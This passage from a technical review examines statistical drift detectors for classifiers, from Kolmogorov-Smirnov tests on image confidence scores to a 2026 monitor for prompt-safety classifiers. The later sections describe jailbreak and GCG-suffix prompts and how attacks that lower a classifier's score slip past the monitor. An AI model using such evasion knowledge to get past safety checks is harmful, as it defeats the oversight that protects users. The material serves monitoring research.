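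An alarm doesn't show which images caused it. In their preprint, Sun and Lampert (2018) also proposed a way to pick out suspicious images. To show the operator 10 images from a batch of 1,000, the monitor divides the range of converted scores into 100 equal bins, finds the fullest one and picks 10 images from it at random. If nothing had changed, each bin would hold 10 images on average, so a much fuller bin probably contains many unfamiliar ones. This worked better than picking images at random from the whole batch. Picking the 10 least confident images worked very well for bats but worse than chance for blue whales and bobcats. When the shift is small, the fullest bin may be full only by chance, since the fullest bin in an unchanged batch typically holds 18 or 19 images.

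### Camera faults

Sun and Lampert also altered the ImageNet test images to imitate faults in a camera or its software. For each fault they recorded the smallest batch size they tried at which the KS test raised an alarm for all 10,000 batches, again at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Fault | MobileNet25 | SqueezeNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | NASNetAlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | 100 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 300 |
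| Moderate sensor noise | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% of pixels black or white | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 80% of pixels black or white | 30 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Half the normal brightness | 10,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 | more than 10,000 |
| Red and blue swapped | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Upside down (vertical flip) | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Mirrored left to right | more than 10,000 | more than 10,000 | more than 10,000 | more than 10,000 | more than 10,000 |

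Detecting the same fault can require a batch more than ten times as large for one network as for another, so an operator can't copy a batch size from someone else's system. Mirroring the images barely changed the scores, probably because the networks were trained on mirrored photographs or learned that objects look much the same either way.

NASNetAlarge was the most accurate of the five networks on ordinary images, and its scores changed the least. Stable scores don't mean its answers were right, though. When random black and white pixels replaced the whole image, its average confidence was higher than on ordinary photographs, and it classified every image as a window screen. The KS test detected this with 50 images because the scores were too similar. With 80% of the pixels replaced, the scores were spread out much as usual, and detection took 1,000 images.

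More damage doesn't always make detection easier. ResNet50's scores fell as blur increased, but some rose again at the strongest levels, and the total variation distance dropped from 0.69 to 0.60. The experiments also don't show which alarms matter, because they measured changes in confidence, not accuracy.

### Changes that leave the scores alone

The confidence score contains less information than the softmax vector. If a fault makes a classifier call every cat a dog and every dog a cat with its usual confidence, KS(conf) doesn't detect it. KS(conf) also doesn't detect when one class becomes more common and another less common, as long as the classifier is equally confident on both.

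Sun and Lampert acknowledge that an attacker who can alter every image in a batch could evade the test by preserving the distribution of scores. This attack has to match only one number per image, while the attack on softmax vectors described earlier had to match nine independent ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the same weakness in fraud detection, where criminals can design transactions that get the same scores as legitimate ones.

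With very large batches, the test has the opposite problem of detecting differences too small to matter. The calibration set also has to grow with the batch, because the threshold ignores error in the estimated distribution function. With 50,000 calibration images and batches of 10,000, the false-alarm rate would average about 2.4% instead of 1%. The two-sample threshold corrects this.

### Repeated images and video frames

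The last three rows of the detection table come from batches that contain one image many times over, as when a transmission fault freezes the picture. No single-image test can detect a frozen ImageNet photograph, since the photograph itself is perfectly ordinary. The KS test detects it because all the scores are the same. If the repeated score converts to $u$, the batch's distribution function jumps from 0 to 1 at $u$, and

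$$D=\max(u,\,1-u)\ge\tfrac12.$$

The exact 1% threshold for ten images is 0.489, so ten copies of any image are enough to raise an alarm. Sun and Lampert report reliable detection from about 30 copies. They may have used the approximate formula, which gives a threshold of 0.515 for ten images. With that threshold, the test would miss the 3% of images with $u$ between 0.485 and 0.515. The two-sided mean test misses a frozen image whose confidence is close to the average, however large the batch.

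This alarm is correct for a frozen feed. But a camera pointed at an empty street also produces nearly identical images, and at 30 frames per second it fills a batch of 1,000 in 33 seconds. The test would raise an alarm although neither the camera nor the street has changed.

Partial repetition is enough to cause false alarms, as in the earlier example of 50 images that each appear four times in a batch of 200. For a batch of 1,000, the rates are:

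| Copies of each image | Different images | False-alarm rate at an intended 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 500 | 14% |
| 4 | 250 | 52% |
| 10 | 100 | 95% |

The false-alarm experiments couldn't reveal this problem because they used randomly drawn ImageNet photographs. The problem may also have made the DAVIS frames slightly easier to detect. These frames come from only 50 clips. If every frame in a clip had the same score, even ordinary clips would typically give a gap of about 0.12 by chance. The AUROC values imply gaps of at least 0.19, so most of the difference is probably real.

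Sun and Lampert list dependent images as an unsolved problem and suggest a more elaborate calibration. The operator could also space out the frames, but at one frame a minute, a batch of 1,000 would take nearly 17 hours to collect.

Some later work underestimates the problem. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies KS tests to the uncertainty of a language model at each successive token. It measures the correlation $\rho$ between neighbouring values and estimates that $n$ values are worth

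$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. The median $\rho$ was 0.061, which leaves 89% of the sample, and the study concludes that dependence costs a little power but doesn't affect the false-alarm rate. That is wrong if the test still uses the threshold for $n$ independent values. By the study's own formula, a test with an intended rate of 5% would falsely reject about 8% of the time at the median correlation and 27% at a correlation of 0.3. Checking correlations isn't always enough either. As Chicheportiche and Bouchaud point out, values can be uncorrelated and still dependent. Daily stock returns, for example, have little correlation, but large moves tend to follow large moves.

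One remedy is the block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive values and so keeps most of the dependence between neighbours. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) found in simulations that 100 or 200 values were enough for roughly correct p-values when the dependence was weak, but that stronger dependence required longer series.

An operator can instead set the threshold on real data in its original order, but this may make the test too insensitive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tried both approaches with detectors other than KS. On two real data streams, thresholds from shuffled data gave false-alarm rates of 68% to 99%. Thresholds from data in its original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors almost no power to detect the changes the experimenters added. Dependence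 explained some of the false alarms, but most came from real drift in the streams.

Even independent images can cause unwanted alarms if the batch covers only some of the normal conditions. A batch from a single night contains no daylight images, so it differs from a reference collected around the clock. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) point out in *Context-Aware Drift Detection* that operators often respond by making the test less sensitive, which also hides the changes they want to find. Their method uses a version of MMD to compare images taken under similar conditions. The operator records a context for each image, such as the time of day, and the method tests for differences that the context doesn't explain.

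Cobb and Van Looveren train a classifier to estimate the probability that an image with a given context comes from the new batch, and they reassign the labels with those probabilities. An ordinary permutation test would not work here because it would mix the labels of day and night images. Their method requires reference images from every context that occurs in use, so a monitor calibrated only by day has nothing to compare night images with.

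## Later comparisons of KS tests on softmax outputs with other detectors

KS tests on a classifier's softmax vector performed best in the comparison in *Failing Loudly*, so later researchers used them as the baseline for new detectors. The baseline was often still competitive on batches of 500 or more images, but it usually did worse than the new detectors on batches of 50 or fewer. The clearest gains came from replacing the softmax vector with a better summary of each image, and some of the detectors that beat the baseline still use a KS test. In every study, the researchers chose the comparison for their own new detector.

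### The same KS tests on a network's inner layers

Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, kept the KS tests and the Bonferroni correction and changed only the numbers they tested. Their method has four steps:

1. For one layer of the network, multiply each input $a_i$ to the layer by each weight $W_{ji}$ that connects it to an output. The resulting table of products is called an activation graph.
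2. Average these tables over 1,000 training images of each class.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its table to each class average, which gives one number per class.
4. Run a KS test on each of these numbers.

The weights are the same in every table, so the distance to class $c$ simplifies to

$$d_c(x)^2=\sum_i\Big(\sum_j W_{ji}^2\Big)\big(a_i(x)-\bar a_{i,c}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar a_{i,c}$ is the average of input $i$ over the training images of class $c$. MAGDiff therefore measures how far the layer's inputs are from those of a typical image of each class, and gives more weight to inputs with strong connections.

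Arnal and colleagues added noise, blur or geometric distortion to images from five datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. They used six strengths and altered 25%, 50% or 100% of the images. The average power over all these settings was:

| Images per sample | KS on softmax | KS on MAGDiff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 7% |
| 50 | 16% | 28% |
| 100 | 25% | 41% |
| 200 | 35% | 55% |
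| 500 | 50% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 80% |

MAGDiff detected more shifts with 200 images than the softmax baseline did with 500. Both used the same test, so the whole gain comes from how MAGDiff summarizes the images.

The MNIST results probably exaggerate that gain, because the baseline rejected too rarely there. On slightly blurred digits, it rejected in none of 1,500 runs with 100 images and none with 200. The Bonferroni correction can't explain this, because even a single KS test on continuous values, at the corrected level of 0.5%, would reject in about six by chance. Many of the stored probabilities may have been exactly equal, which makes the KS test lose power. On CIFAR-10 the baseline did not have this problem, and MAGDiff still led by 81% to 30% with 100 images, half of them noisy.

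On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the softmax baseline beat MAGDiff computed from the last layer by 46% to 45%. MAGDiff reached 54% when computed from two layers earlier. MAGDiff did not improve on the baseline for label shift, which Arnal and colleagues expected because the softmax vector already summarizes the network's information about the class.

More statistical power isn't always useful, because a test can detect shifts that hardly affect accuracy. Blur barely reduced the network's accuracy on MNIST, but with the strongest blur on half the images, MAGDiff detected the shift in 92% of runs with 100 images, compared with 5% for the softmax baseline. An operator who cares only about accuracy might prefer the baseline here.

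### Comparing confidence at ten thresholds

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested one confidence score per image, equal to 1 minus the entropy of the softmax vector. They considered a classifier that classifies an image only when its confidence is above a threshold. Its coverage is the share of images it classifies, which falls when the images become less familiar.

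Before deployment, the method chooses ten thresholds $\theta_j$ that give coverages spread between 10% and 100%. For each threshold it computes a lower bound $b_j$ on the coverage for ordinary images, with 99% confidence. In use, it measures the coverage $\hat c_j$ in a window of new images and averages the shortfalls:

$$V=\frac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max(0,\;b_j-\hat c_j).$$

$V$ then triggers an alarm if it is large enough under a t-test, which checks whether an average differs from zero by more than its estimated noise.

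This statistic is a close relative of the KS statistic. Coverage is 1 minus the distribution function of the confidence, and with 49,000 reference images the bounds are within about 0.01 of the true coverages. So if $F$ and $G$ are the distribution functions for the reference and the window,

$$V\approx\frac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max\big(0,\;G(\theta_j)-F(\theta_j)\big).$$

The KS test uses the largest gap in either direction, while $V$ averages the gaps at ten points and counts only those that indicate lower confidence. $V$ would therefore probably miss Sun and Lampert's bobcats, on which the networks were more confident than usual.

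Bar-Shalom and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and three networks. They set aside 1,000 images, altered them in various ways, and repeated this for 15 random splits. They also tested two collections of unusual photographs, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A. The AUROC for telling shifted windows from unchanged ones was:

| Images in window | ResNet50: KS on softmax | ResNet50: coverage | MobileNetV3: KS on softmax | MobileNetV3: coverage | ViT-T: KS on softmax | ViT-T: coverage |
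|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 78% | 71% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| 20 | 73% | 88% | 84% | 80% | 85% | 91% |
| 50 | 87% | 95% | 89% | 94% | 82% | 94% |
| 100 | 89% | 93% | 92% | 94% | 90% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 88% | 97% |
| 500 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The coverage method has its clearest lead in small windows. Part of this lead may come from how each method summarizes the softmax outputs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the baseline takes the smallest of 1,000 p-values, and with ten images some class often looks unusual by chance. The choice of test also matters. For ResNet50 with 50 images, Bar-Shalom and colleagues got an AUROC of 74% with a t-test on the average entropy and 95% with the coverage method on the same entropies. They didn't try a KS test on the entropy, which would have shown whether their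 new test was necessary.

Reducing each image to one number, as MAGDiff does, also discards information. On images shrunk to 90% of their size, KS on ResNet50's softmax vectors beat MAGDiff with 200 images (91% to 76%) and with 500 (100% to 94%). Using an earlier layer didn't help by itself. With 1,000 images, KS tests on the features just before ResNet50's output layer had an AUROC of 86%, compared with 100% for softmax vectors. MAGDiff's success therefore probably comes partly from its comparison with class averages, as well as from its use of inner layers.

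The FGSM attacks were extremely weak. A step of 0.0001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is about a fortieth of one 8-bit level, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the attack. This step lowered ResNet50's accuracy by five percentage points. The KS baseline detected it with an AUROC of 64% using 50 images and 100% using 500, compared with 88% and 98% for the coverage method.

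Bar-Shalom and colleagues also report that, with a window of ten images and a simulated reference set of one million, their coverage method took 0.0005 seconds and KS on softmax took 95 seconds. Most of that difference is avoidable, because their KS baseline processes the whole reference set for every window. An operator can instead sort the set once and look up each new value in about 20 steps, which comes to 200,000 steps for ten images and 1,000 classes. The coverage method would still need far less memory, because it stores ten thresholds and bounds instead of a billion reference values.

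Its p-values are less reliable than its rankings. The t-test treats an image's results at the ten thresholds as independent, but an image that passes a strict threshold also passes every looser one. By a rough calculation, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about a fifth of unchanged windows of 50 images. This doesn't affect the AUROC, but an operator should set the alarm threshold from unchanged windows rather than from the p-values.

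### Training classifiers to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a method meant to detect only shifts that might make a model less accurate. A KS test can flag any change, including harmless ones such as the slant of the sixes in MNIST. Detectron checks whether classifiers that agree on the training data can easily disagree on the new inputs. If they can, the training data does not determine the predictions on those inputs, and the original model's predictions there are hard to trust.

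Detectron works as follows:

1. Copy the deployed classifier and continue training it to give correct answers on the training data but different answers from the original on the new batch.
2. Remove the inputs on which the copy now disagrees, and train another copy on the rest. Train at most five copies.
3. Record the share of the batch on which any copy disagreed.
4. Compare this with the results of 100 calibration runs on unseen batches of the same size from the original distribution. Raise an alarm if the share is above the 95th percentile.

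For an input that the original puts in class $t$, with $N$ possible classes and new probabilities $\hat y_c$, the disagreement loss is

$$\tilde\ell=-\frac1{N-1}\sum_{c\ne t}\ln\hat y_c.$$

With three classes, this loss is lowest when the copy gives class $t$ probability 0 and each of the others one half. During training, the loss is multiplied by $1/(m+1)$ for a batch of $m$ inputs. The argument for this weight is that, if each answer counts as one point, disagreeing on all of ten inputs is worth only 10/11 of a point, less than one extra correct answer on the training data.

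For each input, a second version of Detectron averages the probabilities from the original model and its copies, then computes the entropy of the average. It runs a KS test on these entropies. The copies were trained on the inputs being tested, so the usual KS threshold doesn't apply, and this version also relies on calibration runs.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection of images made to resemble CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and the UCI heart disease data contains patient records from several countries. Each power estimate comes from 100 batches, at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

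| Data | Inputs | KS on softmax | KS on entropy of an ordinary ensemble | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7% | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 5% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 12% | 68% | 83% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 16% | 14% | 97% | 97% |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 38% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 87% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
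| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 13% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 22% | 32% | 57% | 88% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 46% | 64% | 82% | 100% |

The ordinary ensemble consists of several classifiers trained in the usual way from different random starts. On CIFAR-10.1 with 10 or 20 images, a KS test on its entropies did almost as well as Detectron, so most of the gain over softmax vectors came from the ensemble. On Camelyon17, however, the ordinary ensemble was no better than the baseline, so the gain there came from training on the new batch.

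The heart disease comparison is less controlled because Detectron used decision trees while the softmax baseline used a neural network. The baseline matched Detectron when given 100 patients. The Bonferroni correction doesn't explain the baseline's low power in any of these cases, since Ginsberg and colleagues calibrated the baseline's threshold on unchanged data too.

All three shifts lowered accuracy, so these results don't show whether Detectron also flags harmless shifts. It can miss a harmful shift if the model is so simple that every version trained on the same data makes the same mistakes on the new inputs, because those versions then can't disagree with the original.

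Detectron also requires a lot of computation. Calibration can take up to 500 rounds of training for each batch size, though the operator can do this in advance. Each new batch then needs up to five more rounds. If training goes on too long, the copies learn to disagree on unchanged inputs too, and the test loses power.

### Equal computing time on raw features

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* compares KS tests with multivariate distances under a fixed computing budget. It applies the KS tests to 100 raw features instead of softmax outputs, so the comparison covers the statistical method without the classifier. All the data is synthetic, and every feature in the reference data is an independent standard normal variable.

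The study's own method splits the training data, a reference sample and the new data into small batches. It measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch, then runs a t-test on the differences between the two distances. This avoids the computation a permutation test requires. The study tried the Wasserstein distance, MMD and KL divergence as the distance measure.

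Each method received about 100 million computing steps, enough for 87,900 new observations with KS but only 76 or 100 with a permutation test. The shares of 100 simulations in which each method missed the change were:

| Method | New observations | False alarms | Every mean up by 0.03 | Every variance up by 5% | Every correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS with Bonferroni | 87,900 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
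| Wasserstein, batched | 5,000 | 4% | 91% | 0% | 93% |
| MMD, batched | 10,000 | 3% | 25% | 83% | 63% |
| KL, batched | 10,000 | 6% | 98% | 0% | 5% |
| Wasserstein, permutation | 76 | 4% | 93% | 40% | 76% |
| MMD, permutation | 100 | 4% | 96% | 93% | 92% |
| KL, permutation | 100 | 4% | 95% | 50% | 97% |

(The printed set-up also moves every mean from 0 to 1 in the variance and correlation experiments. This must be a misprint, because the KS test would have detected so large a change every time.)

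KS was best at detecting a change in the mean, partly because it needs so little computation that it can use far more data. In a second experiment with 5,000 new observations for every method, it missed the same change in the mean 13% of the time, compared with 52% for batched MMD. But it missed the change in variance 88% of the time, while the batched Wasserstein and KL methods never missed it. The study did not use equal amounts of data for the permutation tests, so their poor results reflect their computing demands more than their power per observation.

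The KS tests missed the change in correlation because no single feature's distribution had changed, but a KS test on the sum of the features would detect it. If 100 features each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation 0.05, the variance of their sum is 595, compared with 100 if they were uncorrelated. The test would reach its 5% threshold with about 45 observations, given a large reference sample. This works because all the correlations rise together. Other patterns of correlation could leave the distribution of the sum unchanged.

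The study also trained a small neural network to combine the p-values of KS and the three batched distances, using 170 earlier checks whose outcomes were known. The network was right 71% of the time, averaged over one unchanged and twelve changed scenarios, compared with 33% for KS alone. However, the training examples contained the same kinds and sizes of change as the test, and the network's false-alarm rate was 9%.

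### Independent checks

The best available replication, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), repeated three of the *Failing Loudly* methods (KS on raw pixels, KS on random projections, and MMD) but left out KS on softmax vectors. Its detection rates differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. With 1,000 images, neither KS method detected any of the adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10, and MMD detected 7%. The original study's high detection rate for FGSM came from KS on softmax vectors, so the replication doesn't test it.

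The studies by Bar-Shalom and colleagues and by Ginsberg and colleagues are a partial check on the softmax baseline, since neither group had proposed it. In Bar-Shalom and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the baseline came second overall and clearly beat MMD in large windows, although the MMD test could use only 1,000 reference images. On Ginsberg and colleagues' much smaller batches, no older method was consistently best.

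Researchers still use the baseline. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) includes it among several older detectors, and *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) applies it to models that make predictions from tabular data. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses tests on softmax outputs, along with MMD on image features, because neither requires training another model for each new batch.

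## A 2026 monitor for text-safety classifiers

Jun Wen Leong's *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (June 2026) applies the KS test to classifiers that screen prompts sent to a language model. Each classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe, and the monitor tests the stream of these scores. Leong reran the main experiment in October after correcting the code. When traffic switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, the monitor raised an alarm after about 40 prompts on average. The monitor is poorly suited to detecting successful attacks, because a prompt that fools the classifier gets a low score, just as a harmless one does.

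### The stream and the frozen reference

The monitor stores the first $w$ scores of a stream as a fixed reference, where $w$ is 100 or 200. If it kept adding new scores to the reference, a change in traffic would gradually come to look normal. After every new prompt, the monitor computes the two-sample KS statistic between the reference and the latest $w$ scores.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind:

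- harmful prompts that a language model had reworded
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a mixture of English and other languages
- harmful requests placed inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks, which are prompts people wrote to get around a model's safety rules
- harmful prompts with a suffix from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of tokens that lowers the classifier's score

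Leong tested four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with the same architecture, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Testing each classifier with five kinds of prompt, two window sizes and 20 random draws produced 800 streams in total. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 unchanged streams, recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values.

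### Detection rates and delays

The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 streams, but on 68 of them it did so before the new prompts arrived. Leong also paired each stream with an unchanged one and didn't count a detection if the unchanged stream set off an alarm too, which happened in 45 pairs. That left 694 valid detections, or 86.8%. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. For each combination, averaged over both windows, it was:

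| Classifier | Reworded | Singlish | Inside long texts | Jailbreaks | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

The shortest delays are close to the minimum possible for this test. If every new prompt scores above the whole reference, the KS gap grows by $1/w$ per prompt, where $w$ is the window size. Llama Guard's threshold for a window of 200 was 0.163, so reaching it takes 33 such prompts, or fewer if sampling noise adds to the gap. The longer delays suggest that many of the new prompts scored similarly to harmless ones.

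The false-alarm rate on unchanged streams was 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. A 97th-percentile threshold should give about 3%, but with 50 calibration streams the threshold depends almost entirely on the two largest values. The unchanged streams all used the same 500 prompts, and one of the calibration streams consisted of those prompts too, so these rates are not an independent check.

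The switch from harmless to mostly harmful traffic is easy to detect, but it is weak evidence about accuracy, since a working classifier should give harmful prompts high scores. Another problem is that the code cut every text to 1,000 characters. The monitor raised alarms on the long texts even though the classifiers received only the harmless part of 200 of the 300.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In a simulation with DeBERTa-like scores and a window of 100, the KS test detected 80% of changes only when at least 20% of the new prompts were harmful. When 12% were harmful, it detected 55% of changes, after an average of 1,421 prompts. CUSUM, an older method that keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their expected value, detected a change after about 930 prompts when only 4% were harmful. But in one run on more varied harmless traffic, CUSUM raised a false alarm on every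 stream. In another, its false-alarm rate was about 7%, and Leong did not resolve the discrepancy.

### Scores and embeddings

Leong also ran an MMD test on the classifiers' embeddings, the lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers that represent each prompt internally. On 120 streams covering three kinds of shift, it detected every change in the first window it examined. The KS test also raised an alarm on every shifted stream. The two tests' detection delays aren't comparable, because the MMD code ran only after collecting a full window of 100 new prompts, whereas the KS window could contain both old and new ones.

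On Llama Guard, MMD falsely rejected 3 of 30 unchanged windows, while KS had one of its lowest false-alarm rates. With only 30 windows, the difference could easily be chance.

An embedding test would be most useful where the scores look normal. Leong tested this case with 22 GCG prompts that had fooled DeBERTa, lowering its scores to about 0.01. The KS monitor on DeBERTa missed the change in 38 of 40 streams. Llama Guard gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, yet its monitor detected them in only 14 of 40 streams. The small number of prompts probably explains some of the misses. If each appeared once, they made up at most 22% of a window of 100 and 11% of a window of 200. The code also cut off the suffix in 4 of the 22 prompts. Leong reports no MMD test on these prompts, so it is unclear whether embeddings would have revealed the attack.

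### Testing the same stream repeatedly

At a 5% false-alarm rate per window, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 independent windows is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Leong's windows overlap, so the probability grows more slowly, but it keeps growing as long as the monitor runs. The calibrated threshold accounts for repeated testing over only 500 prompts, while a deployed classifier might receive millions.

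*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) contrasts batch tests, which control the false-alarm rate at one fixed sample size, with sequential tests that control it at all sample sizes at once. A common way to build a sequential test is to treat monitoring as a series of bets:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Before each new input arrives, bet that it will differ from the reference in a particular way, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed.
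3. Multiply the stake by the payoff.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake ever reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate.

This works because fair bets keep the expected stake at 1 while the stream is unchanged. If 1,000 monitors run on unchanged streams and each stops betting when its stake reaches 20, their expected total stake stays at 1,000, so on average at most 50 monitors can reach 20, however long they run. This is Ville's inequality. A stake whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale.

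In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) used this method on camera images from a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network tries to tell recent samples from older ones. If nothing has changed, it is right only half the time on average. Each correct guess multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by 1.46, and each wrong guess multiplies it by 0.54. These two factors average to 1. An alarm is raised when the score reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct guesses and keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 1%. The mean delay was 14.9 steps when they added noise to the images and 21.7 steps at an unfamiliar airport.

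The guarantee fails if a bet depends on the score it is placed on. An intermediate version of Leong's code had this error and raised false alarms in 40% of 500-step runs simulated with fair coin tosses. The corrected version raised them in 0.7%.

Betting tests usually take longer to detect a change. On the same 120 streams, with the same 500 reference scores, Leong's betting test had a mean delay of 35.7 prompts, compared with 27.5 for KS. Leong also ran 50 betting tests at once, each starting at a different prompt, which kept false alarms at or below 1% of unchanged streams. But in a simulation where the share of shifted scores rose gradually to 20%, this setup detected the change in 13% of Llama Guard streams, compared with 97% for KS.

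The delay can also grow with the time before the change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) studies betting tests that deduct a small amount on every bet to allow for error in the reference. While nothing changes, these deductions reduce the stake, and the test must recover the loss later. An earlier test of this kind took 24 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation that came immediately, and 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 normal observations.

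Liu and colleagues instead divide the initial stake among many bettors that start at different times, so some of the money is still untouched when the shift comes. After 8,000 normal images, their method detected corrupted ones with a median delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier test. They also prove that any method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm has a delay that grows at least logarithmically with the time before the shift.

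Unlike the KS test, a betting test also requires choosing the right kind of change to bet on. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, found that bets on scores moving up or down almost never detected a change in spread within 1,000 observations, while bets on scores moving towards or away from the tails nearly always did.

### Error from a small reference sample

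A reference of 100 scores is a noisy sample. For a window of 100, the 5% threshold for a single KS test is 0.136 if the reference distribution is known exactly and 0.192 if it comes from 100 stored scores. An operator who used 0.136 with the stored scores would get a false alarm on nearly a third of windows. These errors don't average out over time, because the monitor compares every window with the same unrepresentative sample.

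The number of reference scores affected Leong's comparison of the two tests. An earlier version of the paper reported that the betting test was better than KS at detecting small shares of harmful prompts, but the betting test had used 500 reference scores and KS only 100. With 30% of the new prompts shifted, KS detected 4 of 10 changes. When Leong gave KS the same 500 scores, its calibrated threshold fell from 0.292 to 0.187 and it detected all 10, faster than the betting test did, so Leong withdrew the claim.

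Reference error affects betting tests too. If the reference mean is slightly wrong, a test's bets can win because of that difference even though nothing has changed. In simulations of 500 steps, Leong's betting test had a false-alarm rate of at most 0.8% with the true mean and up to 4.5% with a mean estimated from 500 scores.

Kuang and Xia derive the exact odds for a reference that never changes. The $n$ reference scores divide the line into $n+1$ intervals. If nothing has changed and $N_j$ of the first $t-1$ new scores fell in interval $j$, the next one falls there with probability

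$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}.$$

With 20 reference scores, the first new score has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the chance for the second rises to 2 in 22, because the reference maximum is now more likely to be unusually low. The chance that five new scores in a row exceed the reference maximum is about 1 in 53,000, which is 77 times what it would be if the comparisons were independent.

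The earlier test that Liu and colleagues improved on uses a safety margin instead of exact odds. At 95% confidence with 20 reference scores, a bet wins only if the new score's rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, is more than 0.30 from the middle. With 1,000 reference scores, the margin is 0.04. On corrupted images, with 20 reference scores, Kuang and Xia's method reached 80% detection after 28 images, while the test with the margin had not reached it after 5,000. With 50 reference scores, Kuang and Xia's method needed 20 images and the test with the margin needed 94.

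Running the monitor for longer can't fully make up for a small reference sample. Kuang and Xia prove an upper limit on the power of any test whose false-alarm guarantee holds for every distribution. For normally distributed scores, 100 reference values and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the limit is 64% at a 5% false-alarm rate, however long the monitor runs.

### Adaptation after an alarm

After an alarm, Leong's system uses conformal prediction to decide which classifications to trust. It gives each prompt a set of labels that should include the correct one 90% of the time. To set a cutoff, it takes 300 labelled prompts from before the shift, calculates each prompt's error as one minus the probability the classifier gave the correct label, and uses roughly the 90th percentile of these errors. A new prompt's set contains every label whose error would be below the cutoff if that label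 were correct. The system abstains if the set contains both labels or neither.

The 90% figure is reliable only if old and new prompts come from the same distribution. The system therefore gives more weight to the old prompts that most resemble the new ones. A logistic regression on the embeddings estimates the weights, which the system limits to between 0.1 and 10. The shares of new prompts whose set contained the correct label were:

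| Classifier | Reworded: unweighted | Reworded: weighted | GCG suffix: unweighted | GCG suffix: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 39.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 36.5% | 37.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama Guard | 17.5% | 19.0% | 63.0% | 73.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 19.0% | 19.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% |

The weighting did not restore the intended 10% error rate in any of these cases. (Text-Moderation had never lost it on the GCG prompts.) For every classifier except DeBERTa, the regression separated old and new embeddings perfectly, so all the old prompts got the same minimum weight of 0.1, which changed almost nothing. High dimension alone can produce such a separation. When Leong randomly split unchanged prompts into two groups, the regression for Text-Moderation separated them with 94% accuracy on its training data but only at chance level on new data.

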